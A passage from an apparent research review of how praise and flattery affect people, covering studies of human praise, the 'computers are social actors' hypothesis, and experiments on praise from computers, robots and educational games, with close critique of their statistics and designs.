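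In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), Brummelman and three colleagues observed how 120 Dutch parents praised their children, aged 7 to 11, and then followed the children over time. More inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem later. It also predicted more narcissism, but only among children whose self-esteem was already high. Ordinary praise predicted neither. Cause and effect are hard to separate because adults give more inflated praise to children who already have low self-esteem. Following the same children over time helps, but families that use a lot of inflated praise may differ in other ways that affect self-esteem.

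### Sincere praise and flattery in the brain

People may also enjoy praise less when they know it doesn't depend on how well they did. Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, studied this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They scanned 34 students at Tohoku University in Japan and analysed the data from 31. The students searched for a letter T among many Ls, and after each attempt one of three coloured faces on a screen gave feedback. The first face showed "Excellent! Nice" after a fast correct answer and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. The second showed "Excellent! Nice" at either speed, and the third showed only a row of Xs. The students had practised beforehand, so they knew which face gave the same praise regardless of speed.

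The right nucleus accumbens, a small brain region that responds to rewards such as food and money, was more active during sincere praise than during flattery. But neither kind of praise differed significantly from the row of Xs in this region, so the scans don't clearly show that either was rewarding. The students reported that sincere praise pleased them most, flattery less, and the Xs least, so they got some pleasure even from a compliment that they knew carried no information about their speed. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting praise had a weaker preference for the sincere face over the flattering one.

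The sincere face also gave more information, since only its comments told students whether they had been fast. The difference in brain activity may reflect the value of that information more than a preference for sincerity. The researchers didn't ask whether the praise had changed the students' view of their ability. The praise came from drawn faces that followed a rule and had none of the motives people suspect in a human flatterer.

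### What the speaker knows and wants

How praise affects people's view of their ability depends on what they think the speaker knows. Meyer's paradox requires an evaluator who seems to know how able the person is, and Henderlong and Lepper suggest that children may dismiss praise for hard work if the adult could not have seen how hard they worked. People may also look for less hidden meaning in feedback from some sources than from others. In *Affective feedback from computers*, Mishra (2006) repeated the 1986 experiment with computers as the evaluators and found that participants took the feedback more at face value.

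The effect of praise also depends on why the listener thinks it was given. A pupil who thinks a teacher is being kind learns that the teacher likes them, but little about their ability in maths. People in powerful positions have reason to suspect that subordinates compliment them to win favour. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) found that they discount such praise and think less of the subordinates who offer it. But Henderlong and Lepper note that even adults have trouble detecting insincere flattery when they are its target. A flatterer they trust can therefore still change how they see themselves.

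## Do people respond to praise from a computer as they do to praise from a person?

Praise from a computer, like praise from a person, can put people in a better mood, even when they know the compliments carry no information. There is much less evidence that it makes people try harder or think better of their own ability. People also seem less inclined to look for a hidden judgement behind a computer's compliment, which removes one way human praise can backfire.

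Most experiments on the question test the "computers are social actors" (CASA) hypothesis, which the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the early 1990s. According to this hypothesis, people apply the same social rules to computers as to other people, even though they know that computers are machines.

### The CASA hypothesis

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people's dealings with computers, television and other media are "fundamentally social and natural". Their explanation was that human brains evolved quick, automatic responses to social cues such as praise because, until very recently, only living creatures, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, and that brains have had no time to evolve a different response to the same cues from a machine.

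Nass and Youngme Moon later described these responses as mindless, a term psychologists use for responses that a few familiar cues trigger before the person has considered the rest of the situation. The cues activate a script, which Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, describe as a remembered sequence of behaviour for a common social situation, such as ordering a beer in a bar. A script for receiving a compliment might include feeling pleased and warming to the speaker. A computer can trigger this script because it uses words, responds to what the user has done, and often fills a role that people usually fill, such as tutor. This can happen even though the user would agree, if asked, that the computer has no opinion of them.

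The CASA hypothesis covers only machines that give enough social cues and seem to be the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. Gambino and colleagues say that a stapler with googly eyes does not qualify, but they also point out that nobody has defined how many cues are enough. When an experiment fails to support the hypothesis, a defender of CASA can therefore always reply that the computer gave too few cues.

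In *The media equation and team formation*, Johnson and Gardner (2007) consider two other explanations for social responses to computers. Users might believe that computers are essentially human, or they might be responding to the programmer. The evidence is against both. Most participants in CASA studies were university-educated, experienced computer users, and when researchers questioned them afterwards, they insisted they would never respond socially to a computer. Most also said they had not been thinking of a programmer.

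In 2000, Shyam Sundar and Nass tested the programmer explanation. Some people in their study thought they were dealing with a computer, while others thought they were dealing with a person, such as the programmer, through the computer. The two groups behaved differently, so the first group was probably not treating the computer as a stand-in for its programmer. But the difference is also evidence against the strongest version of CASA, because people did not treat the computer quite as they treated a person.

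### Flattery from a computer

CASA researchers usually take a finding about how people treat each other and rerun the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) did this with the finding that flattery makes people feel good and makes them like the flatterer.

Their 41 participants played a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono later reused the game and describe how it worked in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The participant thought of an animal, and the computer displayed yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal. After a correct guess, the participant thought of a new animal. After a wrong one, the participant typed in a question to help the computer guess better in future, and the computer displayed feedback on that question.

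One group heard beforehand that the compliments they would receive had a real basis. Fogg and Nass called this sincere praise. A second group, the flattery condition, received compliments knowing that they had nothing to do with the quality of their questions. The third group received generic feedback without praise.

Compared with the generic-feedback group, people in the flattery group reported a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. People who received sincere praise responded similarly. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

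The result for self-rated performance is the most surprising, because the flattered participants had been warned that the compliments did not reflect how well they were doing. They may have forgotten the warning or never fully believed it. Or the compliments may have cheered them up, and cheerful people may rate everything more generously, including themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it did not test whether flattery made participants work harder.

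The similarity between flattery and sincere praise is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only about 14 people. An experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference (a d of about 1.1), so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for sincere praise. In the brain-scanning study by Fujiwara and colleagues, sincere praise pleased students more than flattery did, but each student received both kinds and could compare them.

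No human praised anyone in the experiment, which is a bigger problem for the claim that human and computer flattery have the same effects. Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier psychological research on flattery between people, which used different participants, tasks and compliments. They showed that the effects of computer and human flattery run in the same direction, but not that they are equally strong. Johnson and Gardner make this point about most CASA studies, and argue that researchers should change only the source label.

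Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, compared how people react to good and bad news from a person and from a computer. They interviewed 40 psychology students for an imaginary job. Every student heard the same ten recorded questions, in a man's voice distorted to pass for either a person or a machine. Half the students believed that the interviewer was a person in another room, and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program. At the end, the interviewer told each student whether they had got the job.

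Acceptance made students more excited, more curious and more positive towards the interviewer than rejection did, whether the interviewer was presented as a person or a computer. On a seven-point scale, excitement rose by 0.9 points after acceptance by the supposed person and by 0.7 after acceptance by the supposed computer. During the interview, however, students smiled more and did more to fill silences when they thought a person was listening.

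These results suggest that people can be equally pleased by good news from either source while making less effort to impress a computer. The evidence is tentative because each combination of label and verdict had only ten students. For students' impressions of the interviewer, Aharoni and Fridlund put the experiment's statistical power below 0.3, so it would have missed a real difference more than 70% of the time. Getting a job is also more than a compliment. And because every student received a verdict, we can't tell how much of the gap between accepted and rejected students came from pleasure at acceptance and how much from disappointment at rejection.

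### When flattery works less well

In 2004, Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles repeated the guessing game with experienced and inexperienced computer users. Flattery improved the experienced users' mood and their opinion of the computer's performance, and they tended to believe what it told them. Inexperienced users did not show this pattern. Most of the computer users the researchers asked informally expected people who know computers well to be immune to flattery. According to Miura and Nittono's account of the study, even the experienced users did not like the computer any more for flattering them.

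Johnson and Gardner explain this by practice. People pay less attention to a task they have done many times, and so are more likely to respond to it automatically. An experienced driver may arrive home with no memory of the journey, and an experienced computer user may take in a compliment without thinking about where it came from. Johnson and Gardner caution that little other evidence links experience to social responses.

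In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Lee, 2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. The computer gave everyone factual feedback and also praised some players' performance. It communicated either through text with a cartoon character or through synthetic speech. The praise improved people's impressions of the computer and their ratings of its performance, but only with the text and cartoon, and only among women.

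Flattery also made Lee's participants more suspicious that the computer's feedback was wrong and less likely to follow its suggestions. They seem to have treated the compliments as evidence about the computer's reliability. A purely automatic response to praise would not easily explain this, and effusive praise from a person can arouse suspicion too.

*The more humanlike, the better?* (2010) compared synthetic speech with recorded human speech in a similar trivia game. The human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery, so the artificial sound of synthetic speech probably doesn't explain why speech weakened them. The human voice did lead people who relied more on intuition, or less on analysis, to think better of the computer and follow more of its suggestions.

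Miura and Nittono's two experiments are more useful for studying self-assessment, because participants judged their own performance. In the first, 72 Japanese students answered 25 trivia questions, each with two possible answers. Alongside the results for most questions, the screen showed one group compliments, another criticisms and a third no comment. Afterwards the students estimated how many questions they had got right. The average estimate was 12.7 in the praised group, 13.2 in the criticised group and 12.5 in the group that received no comment. None of these differences was statistically significant.

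The praised students rated the computer as less responsible and sensible than the students who received no comments did. Some said they found the compliments hard to believe or felt annoyed. Miura and Nittono suspect that these students took the compliments as sarcasm. For instance, one message expressed surprise that someone like the student had got a question wrong.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote simpler messages and returned to Fogg and Nass's guessing game. They told students that the computer was still learning and that its feedback was random. After excluding 10 students with extreme answers, they analysed the results of 50. Praise made students calmer, averaging 8.6 on a scale from 3 to 12, against 7.3 without comments. But it did not significantly raise their ratings of their own performance, their sense of being capable at the task, their self-esteem or their wish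 to continue. It also did not increase the amount of extra data entry they were willing to do for the computer afterwards.

Telling people that feedback is random may not fully persuade them. When Miura and Nittono asked students how far the messages had reflected their performance, the average answer was 4.9 out of 10. Even so, the praised students did not rate their work more highly. The groups were small enough to hide a modest effect, but the result is still a reason to doubt that Fogg and Nass's finding about self-rated performance is reliable. The evidence that computer flattery improves people's mood is better, although the type of mood affected has varied between studies.

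### Motivation and learning

Two experiments from 2004 looked at outcomes closer to the ones teachers care about. In one of them, *Social Presence and Children* (Bracken and Lombard, 2004), a computer gave 42 children aged eight to ten either praise or neutral feedback. The researchers measured memory, perceived ability and intrinsic motivation, and concluded that social responses to the computer could improve both recall and recognition of what the children had learned. Comparing praise with neutral feedback is a fairer test of praise than comparing it with criticism. But the researchers took the expected effects of a teacher's praise from earlier work, so this experiment does not directly compare computers with teachers either.

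Chiasson (2004) also tested praise with children, along with politeness and teamwork, and found little evidence that children respond socially to computers. The children responded positively whether or not the software included social features. If children enjoy a program anyway, a compliment may add little to their enjoyment. The evidence is too thin and mixed to conclude that praise from a computer helps children learn.

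*Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) compared praise and criticism from a computer in a study of adults. The 134 participants read 30 trivia facts on a computer and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. In the praise condition, the computer responded to correct answers with comments such as "Wow! You are doing a fine job!" and to wrong answers with a polite request to try again. In the criticism condition, it responded to wrong answers with comments such as "No, what is wrong with you" and to correct answers with just "OK". Half of each group only read the comments, and the other half also heard them through headphones.

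Drawing on Meyer's research, Bracken and colleagues predicted that criticism from a computer would make people feel more able and more motivated than praise would, because praise for easy work can imply low ability. Overall, the praised and criticized groups did not differ significantly in perceived ability (p = 0.13), motivation (p = 0.52) or the number of facts they recalled (10.1 after criticism and 9.3 after praise, p = 0.47). Praise did make people think the computer was nicer.

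Bracken and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that written criticism increased motivation, perceived ability and recall. The effect of criticism on motivation did depend on how people received it. Those who only read criticism had the highest average, 2.86 on a nine-point scale, and those who also heard it had the lowest, 2.16. The praised groups averaged 2.60 and 2.66. On perceived ability and recall, people who only read the comments did better than people who also heard them, whether the comments were praise or criticism. Bracken and colleagues suggest that a short delay before the spoken comments made them awkward.

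The study's questions about perceived ability included how easy the task had been, which is not the same as how able a person feels. The researchers asked people about their motivation after the task but did not observe whether anyone chose to continue. No group received neutral feedback throughout, so praise and criticism could both have raised motivation, or both lowered it, by similar amounts. Bracken and colleagues speculate that constant praise in educational software may be self-defeating, because users may feel that the computer thinks they are stupid.

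### What a computer's praise implies about ability

Bracken and colleagues' speculation depends on users reasoning about a computer as they would about a teacher. Mishra tested this more directly by repeating the 1986 experiment with computers in place of the human evaluators. In the original experiment, learners who received praise typically came to believe that they had done badly on an earlier test. Mishra looked at how praise and blame from a computer affected participants' motivation and view of their own ability.

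The participants responded to the computer's praise and blame, as CASA predicts. But they took the feedback at "face value" and did not think as deeply about the intentions behind it as people seem to with a human evaluator. When a person praises someone for easy work, the praise can imply that the recipient has low ability. That implication therefore appears to have been lost, or at least much weakened, when the praise came from a computer.

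One possible reason is that learners might wonder why a teacher praised them, but not why a simple program did, because they know someone programmed it to display compliments. The program has no opinion about how hard they had to try, so they can't infer one from its praise.

Or the learner may doubt that the computer knows enough about their ability for Meyer's paradox to apply. An experiment could separate these two explanations by telling participants that the program had analysed their earlier test and was adjusting its praise to what it expected of them. If they then took praise for easy work as an insult, it would mean that Mishra's participants had thought the computer didn't know their ability. If they still took the praise at face value, the more likely reason would be that they don't attribute intentions to machines. The answer matters for chatbots because a chatbot with access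 to a student's earlier essays can judge that student better than a program that only marks answers.

Mishra's comparison has the same weakness as Fogg and Nass's. It compares people who dealt with computers to people who dealt with human evaluators in a different experiment twenty years earlier. Many adults don't show the paradox even with human evaluators, so some of the difference could come from who took part or how the researchers asked their questions. A new experiment with both kinds of evaluator would settle this.

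Mishra's finding weakens the broad claim that people treat computers just as they treat people, but it fits the idea of a mindless response fairly well. Feeling pleased by "Very good!" takes almost no thought, while working out that the compliment implies low ability takes several steps that a person responding mindlessly would not take. On this view, praise from a computer triggers the quick part of the human response to praise but not the slower reasoning about what the person giving it must think.

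Flattery made Lee's participants doubt the computer's feedback. But people can doubt whether feedback is accurate without wondering what the evaluator secretly thinks, just as they can distrust a faulty thermometer without suspecting it of a motive. Lee had also told participants that the computer might be wrong, which gave them a reason to check.

In the virtual-classroom experiments of 2026, praise did not make children feel less smart, but the teacher was a character in a computer program. If people look for fewer hidden meanings in praise from machines, the results may apply less well to human teachers. However, the children did seem to think that the virtual teacher liked them, so they were attributing at least one attitude to it.

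Taking praise at face value keeps people from hearing an insult in a kind remark, but it may also leave them more open to undeserved compliments, which they would doubt if they suspected the flatterer's motives. If people see no motive to suspect in a computer, its inaccurate compliment could affect their self-assessment more than the same compliment from a colleague who wants a favour. None of the experiments here included a human flatterer to test that prediction.

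### Has CASA held up?

The best-known challenge to CASA concerns politeness rather than praise of the user. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In 1994, Nass and colleagues reported that people show the same courtesy to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated that experiment as closely as possible, using the original scripts and materials.

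Participants read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then told every participant that the same eight answers were correct, and displayed praise for its own performance as a tutor. Participants rated that performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. In 1994, with only ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. In Heyselaar's replication, with 132 people, the average was 5.7 on both.

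Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day had mostly used them for word processing and email, so a computer that commented on its own performance was a novelty. The replication can't establish this, because it tested one kind of computer at one point in time. The 1994 result could also have been a fluke, or a large overestimate of a small effect, as results from tiny samples often are. Heyselaar also suggests that today's participants may have assumed that all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines.

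The novelty explanation also makes it too easy for researchers to call a technology familiar whenever the effect fails to appear, unless they measure how novel it seems to participants before the experiment. Heyselaar counts a robot that asked for help in 2016 as new enough to produce social responses, but a text-based chatbot in 2003 as too familiar, even though few people had much experience of chatbots then.

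A study with robots did not reproduce the politeness finding either. In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 people talk briefly with a robot and then rate it. The same robot, a different robot or a tablet computer asked for the ratings. People did not give significantly kinder ratings when the robot they had talked to was asking. Leichtmann and Nitsch warn that small samples and unvalidated measures may have led researchers to overestimate such effects, and they say their own study also had too little statistical power.

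Neither of these failed replications involved praise for the participants, so they don't show that computer praise no longer affects people. A person might enjoy a compliment from a computer without feeling any need to spare its feelings. But both results are evidence against Reeves and Nass's claim that social responses to machines are automatic and universal, which was a major reason to expect computer praise to work like human praise.

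Other experiments have found differences by varying only what people believed about their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, asked 130 students to imagine that they had survived a plane crash in the desert and to rank 12 items by usefulness. Each student then discussed the ranking by text with a partner. Some believed the partner was another student in the next room and others believed it was a computer program, but all of them received replies from the same script.

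Students who thought they were talking to a person wrote longer comments (an average of 35 words instead of 28) and spent more time on each one (89 seconds instead of 72). They also made an average of 11.9 remarks about the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and requests for the partner's opinion, compared with 2.8 among students who thought they were talking to a program. Both groups thought their partner was equally expert, so a lower opinion of the program's knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

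Shechtman and Horowitz measured how people behave towards a partner, not how they respond to a partner's praise. Their results could still matter for praise. A compliment from a teacher or friend may motivate people partly because they want to keep that person's good opinion, and the students put much less effort into their relationship with a program. Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund's students smiled less at a supposed computer.

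Johnson and Gardner review several comparisons of how people respond to a partner they believe is a computer or a person. In most of them, people responded socially to both, but more strongly to the supposed person. In one, people found a joking partner equally funny and likeable either way, but laughed more and spent longer on the task when they thought it was human. In a 2002 study by Jettmar and Nass, however, the direction of the effect changed. People who were confident about the task did better when they thought a person was monitoring them and worse when they thought a computer was, while the reverse was true of those who were not confident.

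Johnson and Gardner still describe both reactions as social, and they interpret one of their own results similarly. Experienced users who had a computer as a teammate rated its information lower, which they compare to the way groups turn against a disappointing member. That may be right, but if both liking and disliking a computer support the hypothesis, it is hard to say what result would count against it. A claim that praise from a computer raises motivation as much as praise from a person would be much easier to test.

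### Scripts for machines

Gambino and colleagues think CASA should be extended rather than abandoned. They agree that people often respond to machines mindlessly, but argue that people no longer have to rely on scripts from human conversation. Over decades of using computers, phones and voice assistants, they have had time to learn scripts specific to machines. For example, someone who has seen "Amazing!" after every exercise in a language app might come to ignore the word as automatically as they would once have smiled at it.

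This would explain why people are sometimes less polite or sociable with machines without thinking about it. Mishra's results could fit too, if people have also learned that computers' compliments have only their literal meaning. But Gambino and colleagues suggest that CASA may instead have failed because participants noticed they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one. Most experiments did not check whether participants were responding mindlessly, so we can't use them to distinguish between these explanations.

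The proposal also has a problem similar to CASA's. If people may follow either a human script or a machine script, almost any result fits the theory. To test it, researchers would have to find out in advance what people expect from a machine's praise, then predict how each of them will respond.

The accounts conflict most clearly over the effect of experience with computers. Johnson and Gardner think experience makes people respond more automatically, and therefore more socially. Heyselaar thinks familiarity removes the social response, and Gambino and colleagues think it gives people different scripts to follow. The 2004 flattery study supports Johnson and Gardner, but it compared more and less experienced people at one time, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Heyselaar compared two periods almost thirty years apart, and much besides familiarity had changed between them.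 A better test than either would follow the same people for months as they get used to praise from a new system.

The disagreement affects how far these older experiments apply to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result for desktop computers but expects CASA to apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues. If people respond to chatbots because they are new, compliments should lose their effect on those who use one every day. But if the richer cues produce the response, compliments should continue to work, and may work better than the on-screen praise Fogg and Nass tested.

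## Does praise from robots and teaching software make people try harder?

In some experiments, people persisted longer or improved more when a robot or program praised them, but in others praise made no difference to performance. The gains were mostly small, and the praise often came with something else that could explain them, such as information about speed, points in a game or a voice in the room. Very few of the experiments also tested the same praise from a person.

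### Improving a skill overnight

*Two is better than one* (Shiomi, Okumura and colleagues, 2020) studied whether praise helps people get better at a skill between one day and the next. The participants, 96 young adults in Japan, typed the sequence 4, 1, 3, 2, 4 repeatedly for 30 seconds, as quickly and accurately as they could. They made 12 attempts on the first day. After each one, either a 28-centimetre robot or an animated copy of it on a screen made a comment.

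Some participants heard only neutral comments, mostly about how many attempts were left. Others heard two sentences of praise each time, such as "your typing speed seems faster than in the previous trial". A third group heard one sentence of praise from each of two robots, or two animated copies, so the total amount of praise stayed the same.

To stop people from practising, the researchers told everyone that the next day's task would be different. It was the same task, but with neutral comments for everyone. The table compares the average score on the last three attempts of day 1 with the average on the first three of day 2. The gains are calculated from these averages.

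| Who commented on day 1 | End of day 1 | Start of day 2 | Overnight gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, no praise | 155.0 | 160.7 | 3.7% |
| One robot, praise | 160.4 | 172.9 | 7.8% |
| Two robots, praise | 153.8 | 176.3 | 14.6% |
| One animated agent, no praise | 145.8 | 150.0 | 2.9% |
| One animated agent, praise | 158.9 | 168.1 | 5.8% |
| Two animated agents, praise | 145.3 | 162.2 | 11.6% |

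With the results for robots and animations combined, people improved by about 3% without praise, 7% with praise from one agent and 13% with praise from two. All three differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but the difference between robots and animations was not.

The advantage of two agents over one is less convincing than these percentages make it look. On day 2 the praised participants scored almost the same, 170.5 with one agent and 169.3 with two. Those with two agents gained more because they had finished day 1 about 10 points lower. That gap could easily be chance, but the agents had already been praising people for a whole session, so praise may already have affected the day 1 scores. The comparison with no praise is more convincing. The unpraised participants finished day 1 at 150.4, about level with those who had two agents, and reached only 155.4 the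 next day.

It's also unclear whether the praised participants tried harder. Skills can improve during a break from practice, as the brain consolidates what it has learned, and Shiomi and colleagues think praise strengthened this process. But people who had enjoyed the compliments may just have put more effort into typing the next day. Many of the compliments also included information about people's speed or accuracy, which the neutral comments rarely did.

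Shiomi and colleagues conclude that praise from artificial agents improves skills similarly to praise from people, but their experiment didn't include praise from people. They used the design of a 2012 study by Sugawara and colleagues, replacing the human experimenter whom participants had watched on video with artificial agents. As with Fogg and Nass's work on flattery, comparing separate experiments can't show that the two effects are equally large.

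The agent's physical presence made little difference in the typing task. *Designing motivational agents* (Mumm and Mutlu, 2011) earlier examined praise, comparison with other people, and embodiment, meaning whether feedback comes from a character with a body. Shiomi and colleagues cite that work as evidence that praise from an agent can improve motivation. The distinction between praise and comparison matters because comparison lowered children's motivation in Corpus and colleagues' research, and some of the compliments in the typing task were for being above average.

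### Praise for toddlers

One experiment did include a human who gave the same praise as the robot. In *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence*, Ishibashi, Shinya and colleagues (2026) gave children aged 18 to 24 months a rod and disks that they could not slide onto it, because the researchers had blocked the hole in each disk with a glued-on sponge or rubber band. They measured how many seconds of a two-minute period each child spent trying to fit a disk or remove the obstacle.

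Each child did the task once with praise and once without. CommU, a child-shaped robot about 30 centimetres tall, praised 30 of the children, and a person praised the other 28. Every ten seconds the child heard "you are doing well", "keep it up" or "you're working hard", whether they were struggling with a disk or had wandered off.

With the robot, the children tried for an average of 26.3 seconds without praise and 32.2 with it. With the person, they tried for 21.0 seconds without praise and 24.9 with it. After allowing for age, sex and how long the children looked at the robot or person, the researchers estimated that praise added 5.1 seconds (p = 0.04). They found no significant difference between the effects of the robot's praise and the person's (p = 0.63).

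The experiment was too imprecise to show whether the two kinds of praise work equally well. The person's praise added an estimated 2.4 seconds less than the robot's, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 12.2 seconds less to 7.4 seconds more. Praise added only about 5 seconds overall, so the experiment might well have produced the same result even if the person's praise had no effect, or twice the effect of the robot's.

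To show that two effects are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. The interval here extends almost 10 seconds on either side of the estimate, and its width shrinks only with the square root of the number of children. If researchers chose 2 seconds as the difference that matters, narrowing the interval to 2 seconds on either side would take about 24 times as many toddlers, or roughly 1,400.

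The evidence for an effect of the robot's praise alone is weaker than the evidence for praise overall. When Ishibashi and colleagues allowed the effect to differ between robot and person, they estimated that the robot's praise added 6.2 seconds, with an interval from −0.6 to 13.0 (p = 0.07). The effect was statistically significant only when both groups were combined.

The toys may also be a problem. The paper states that the order of praise and no praise was random, as was the order of the sponge and rubber band. But in its description of the session without praise, the experimenter takes away the disks from the praise session and brings out new ones with rubber bands. If this happened with every child, praise always came first, with the sponge, and no praise came second, with the rubber band. The children might then have tried longer with praise because a sponge is more fun to pick at,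 or because they weren't yet tired. Either effect would occur with both the robot and the person, so it would also make the two kinds of praise look similar. The description may only be an example of one session, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

Even if the toys were properly mixed, the silent sessions are a weak comparison. A voice every ten seconds could keep a toddler at a task no matter what it said, and Ishibashi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a robot that makes meaningless sounds. They also mention a 2021 study by Shiomi's group in which preschool children spent longer learning English with two praising robots than with one, but the children may have stayed for the extra robot rather than the praise.

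### When praise makes no difference to performance

Ahmed, Giuliani and Bremner (2024), in *Influencing Human Performance*, recruited 200 adults online to count the boxes containing a particular shape in a series of picture puzzles. After every three puzzles, one group saw a video of a palm-sized robot that praised them aloud. For a second group, the robot showed approval through movements, facial expressions and sounds. For a third, it gave only instructions. A fourth group read the praise as text, with no robot. Participants in the praise groups received approval whether or not their answers were right.

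The groups did not differ significantly in performance (p = 0.77) or in how demanding they found the task. The result is useful because the experiment had separate controls for the robot and for the praise, but it is weak evidence that robot praise has no effect. The puzzles were easy, so there was little room to improve, and a robot in a short video may have less influence than one on the desk.

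Ahmed and colleagues also excluded anyone who got less than 75% right or averaged under eight seconds a puzzle, because they judged that these people weren't paying attention. But praise was expected to affect both accuracy and time. If it stopped some people from rushing, excluding those who rushed would have hidden part of its effect. The exclusions left 161 participants, fewer than the 180 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

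Some participants guessed that the robot was there to get more work out of them and stopped early. Self-determination theory predicts this reaction when praise from a person feels controlling. Vennemeyer and colleagues reasoned that users generally don't suspect an AI of praising them for strategic reasons, but people can still suspect whoever set up the machine. They might similarly suspect an employer who installs a praising robot, or a company whose app praises its users for staying.

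In another experiment by Shiomi's group, described in JST News' *Robots can facilitate compliment propagation and circulation among humans* (2023), participants did monotonous tasks while a robot gave them polite, neutral or impolite encouragement. Polite and impolite encouragement improved performance by similar amounts, although the impolite kind made people more anxious. Participants who received polite encouragement were also more inclined to praise others afterwards, while those the robot had provoked stopped complimenting others. If rudeness works as well as kindness, the improvement may come from feeling watched or challenged, which a robot can make people feel with or without a compliment.

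### Praise for ability and for effort

Research on human praise suggests that a machine should motivate people more by praising effort or strategy than by praising ability, at least once the task gets difficult. In Mueller and Dweck's experiments, children praised for intelligence persisted less after a failure than children praised for effort.

Praising a person can have a different effect from praising what they did, even when the praise is only text on a screen. Newswise's *Study Finds Children With Low Self-Esteem Are Often Praised for Personal Qualities* describes an experiment in which children played a computer game and received "Wow, you're great!", "Wow, you did a great job!" or no praise after the first round. Children who then lost the second round felt much more ashamed if they had received "Wow, you're great!", especially if they had low self-esteem. But the compliments supposedly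 came from the site's webmaster, so the children thought a person had written them. The researchers also measured shame, which may or may not affect how long a child keeps playing.

In *I Have to Praise You Like I Should?* (2022), Allan, Vonasch and Bartneck had a robot give the praise in its own name. 100 adults in New Zealand read an article claiming either that intelligence is mostly genetic or that it mostly depends on environment. They then had three minutes to read a confusing passage by Freud and two minutes to answer questions about it. A small humanoid robot told them they had done very well and got 60% right. It added either "You must be smart at these questions" or "You must have worked hard at these questions".

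People who had read that intelligence is fixed rated the robot much higher after ability praise than after effort praise. On a five-point scale, the ratings were 4.26 versus 2.96 for intelligence and 4.24 versus 3.38 for likeability. People who had read that intelligence can change liked the robot about equally after either kind of praise.

These ratings are of the robot, and nobody measured whether the participants tried harder afterwards. The study also had no unpraised group and no human evaluator. Dweck's research suggests the more popular compliment could be worse for persistence, so a company that chose its robot's compliments by user ratings might pick the wrong kind.

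The low ratings after effort praise may mean that some participants took it as an insult. Corpus and Good warn that effort praise from people can signal low ability. Mishra's participants took a computer's praise at face value, but Allan and colleagues gave theirs a page describing the robot's supposed reasoning abilities, and the robot claimed to see a pattern in their answers. It also told the experimenter, in front of the participant, that the participant was not a top performer but was "quite a hard worker". People may look for a hidden judgment in a machine's praise if they think the machine has assessed them. But Allan's participants had also just read that effort counts for little, so they may instead have thought the robot was wrong about what matters.

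Allan and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment with 44 children aged 6 to 10 who used science-learning software that praised their effort. Some heard the praise only through headphones, while for others a robot appeared to speak it. Over several months, belief that people can become smarter rose significantly among the children with the robot but not among the others. However, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly, and the groups came from different classrooms. A robot can also encourage this belief without giving praise. In *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer* (2017), a robot took turns with children at solving puzzles and behaved like someone who thinks ability can grow, and the children later expressed that view more strongly. Neither result shows that the children worked harder.

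### Brain Points

Two much larger experiments tested machine praise for effort in a computer game. O'Rourke, Haimovitz and colleagues, in *Brain Points* (2014), studied 15,000 players of Refraction, a game that teaches fractions. Players split a laser beam so that each spaceship gets the right fraction of its power. Most players were probably in primary school, but the researchers had data only on what they did in the game.

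Half the players got a version that rewarded how they worked. They earned "brain points" for trying a new idea, clearing the board to start again, making a fraction they needed or making ten different moves. To make cheating harder, the game gave points only when a player had done two of these things. A short message such as "New Idea" or "Working Hard" appeared with the points, and players saw praise such as "You worked hard and tried new ideas!" at the end of the level. The other half earned "fraction points" for finishing levels and were simply told which fractions they had made. The first version began with an animation teaching that the brain gets stronger when people struggle, and the second with one teaching that fractions are used throughout maths.

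Players with brain points played for a median of 118 seconds, 33% longer than the 89 seconds for players without them. The researchers classify this effect as very small (r = 0.07) because playing times varied widely. If you picked one player at random from each version, the one with brain points would have played longer about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Players with brain points also used the rewarded strategies slightly more often, 2.49 times a minute instead of 2.18.

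The extra persistence didn't clearly carry over to harder work without rewards. Anyone who lasted 30 minutes reached a very hard level that gave no points in either version. The two groups spent about as long on it and were equally likely to skip it or quit, but 11% of players with brain points solved it, compared with 18% of the others. The brain-points version seems to have kept more of the weaker players in the game, so the lower rate probably doesn't mean that brain points made anyone worse at fractions. Among the long-lasting players whose skill the researchers could grade, 49% of those with brain points were strugglers, compared with 37% in the other version.

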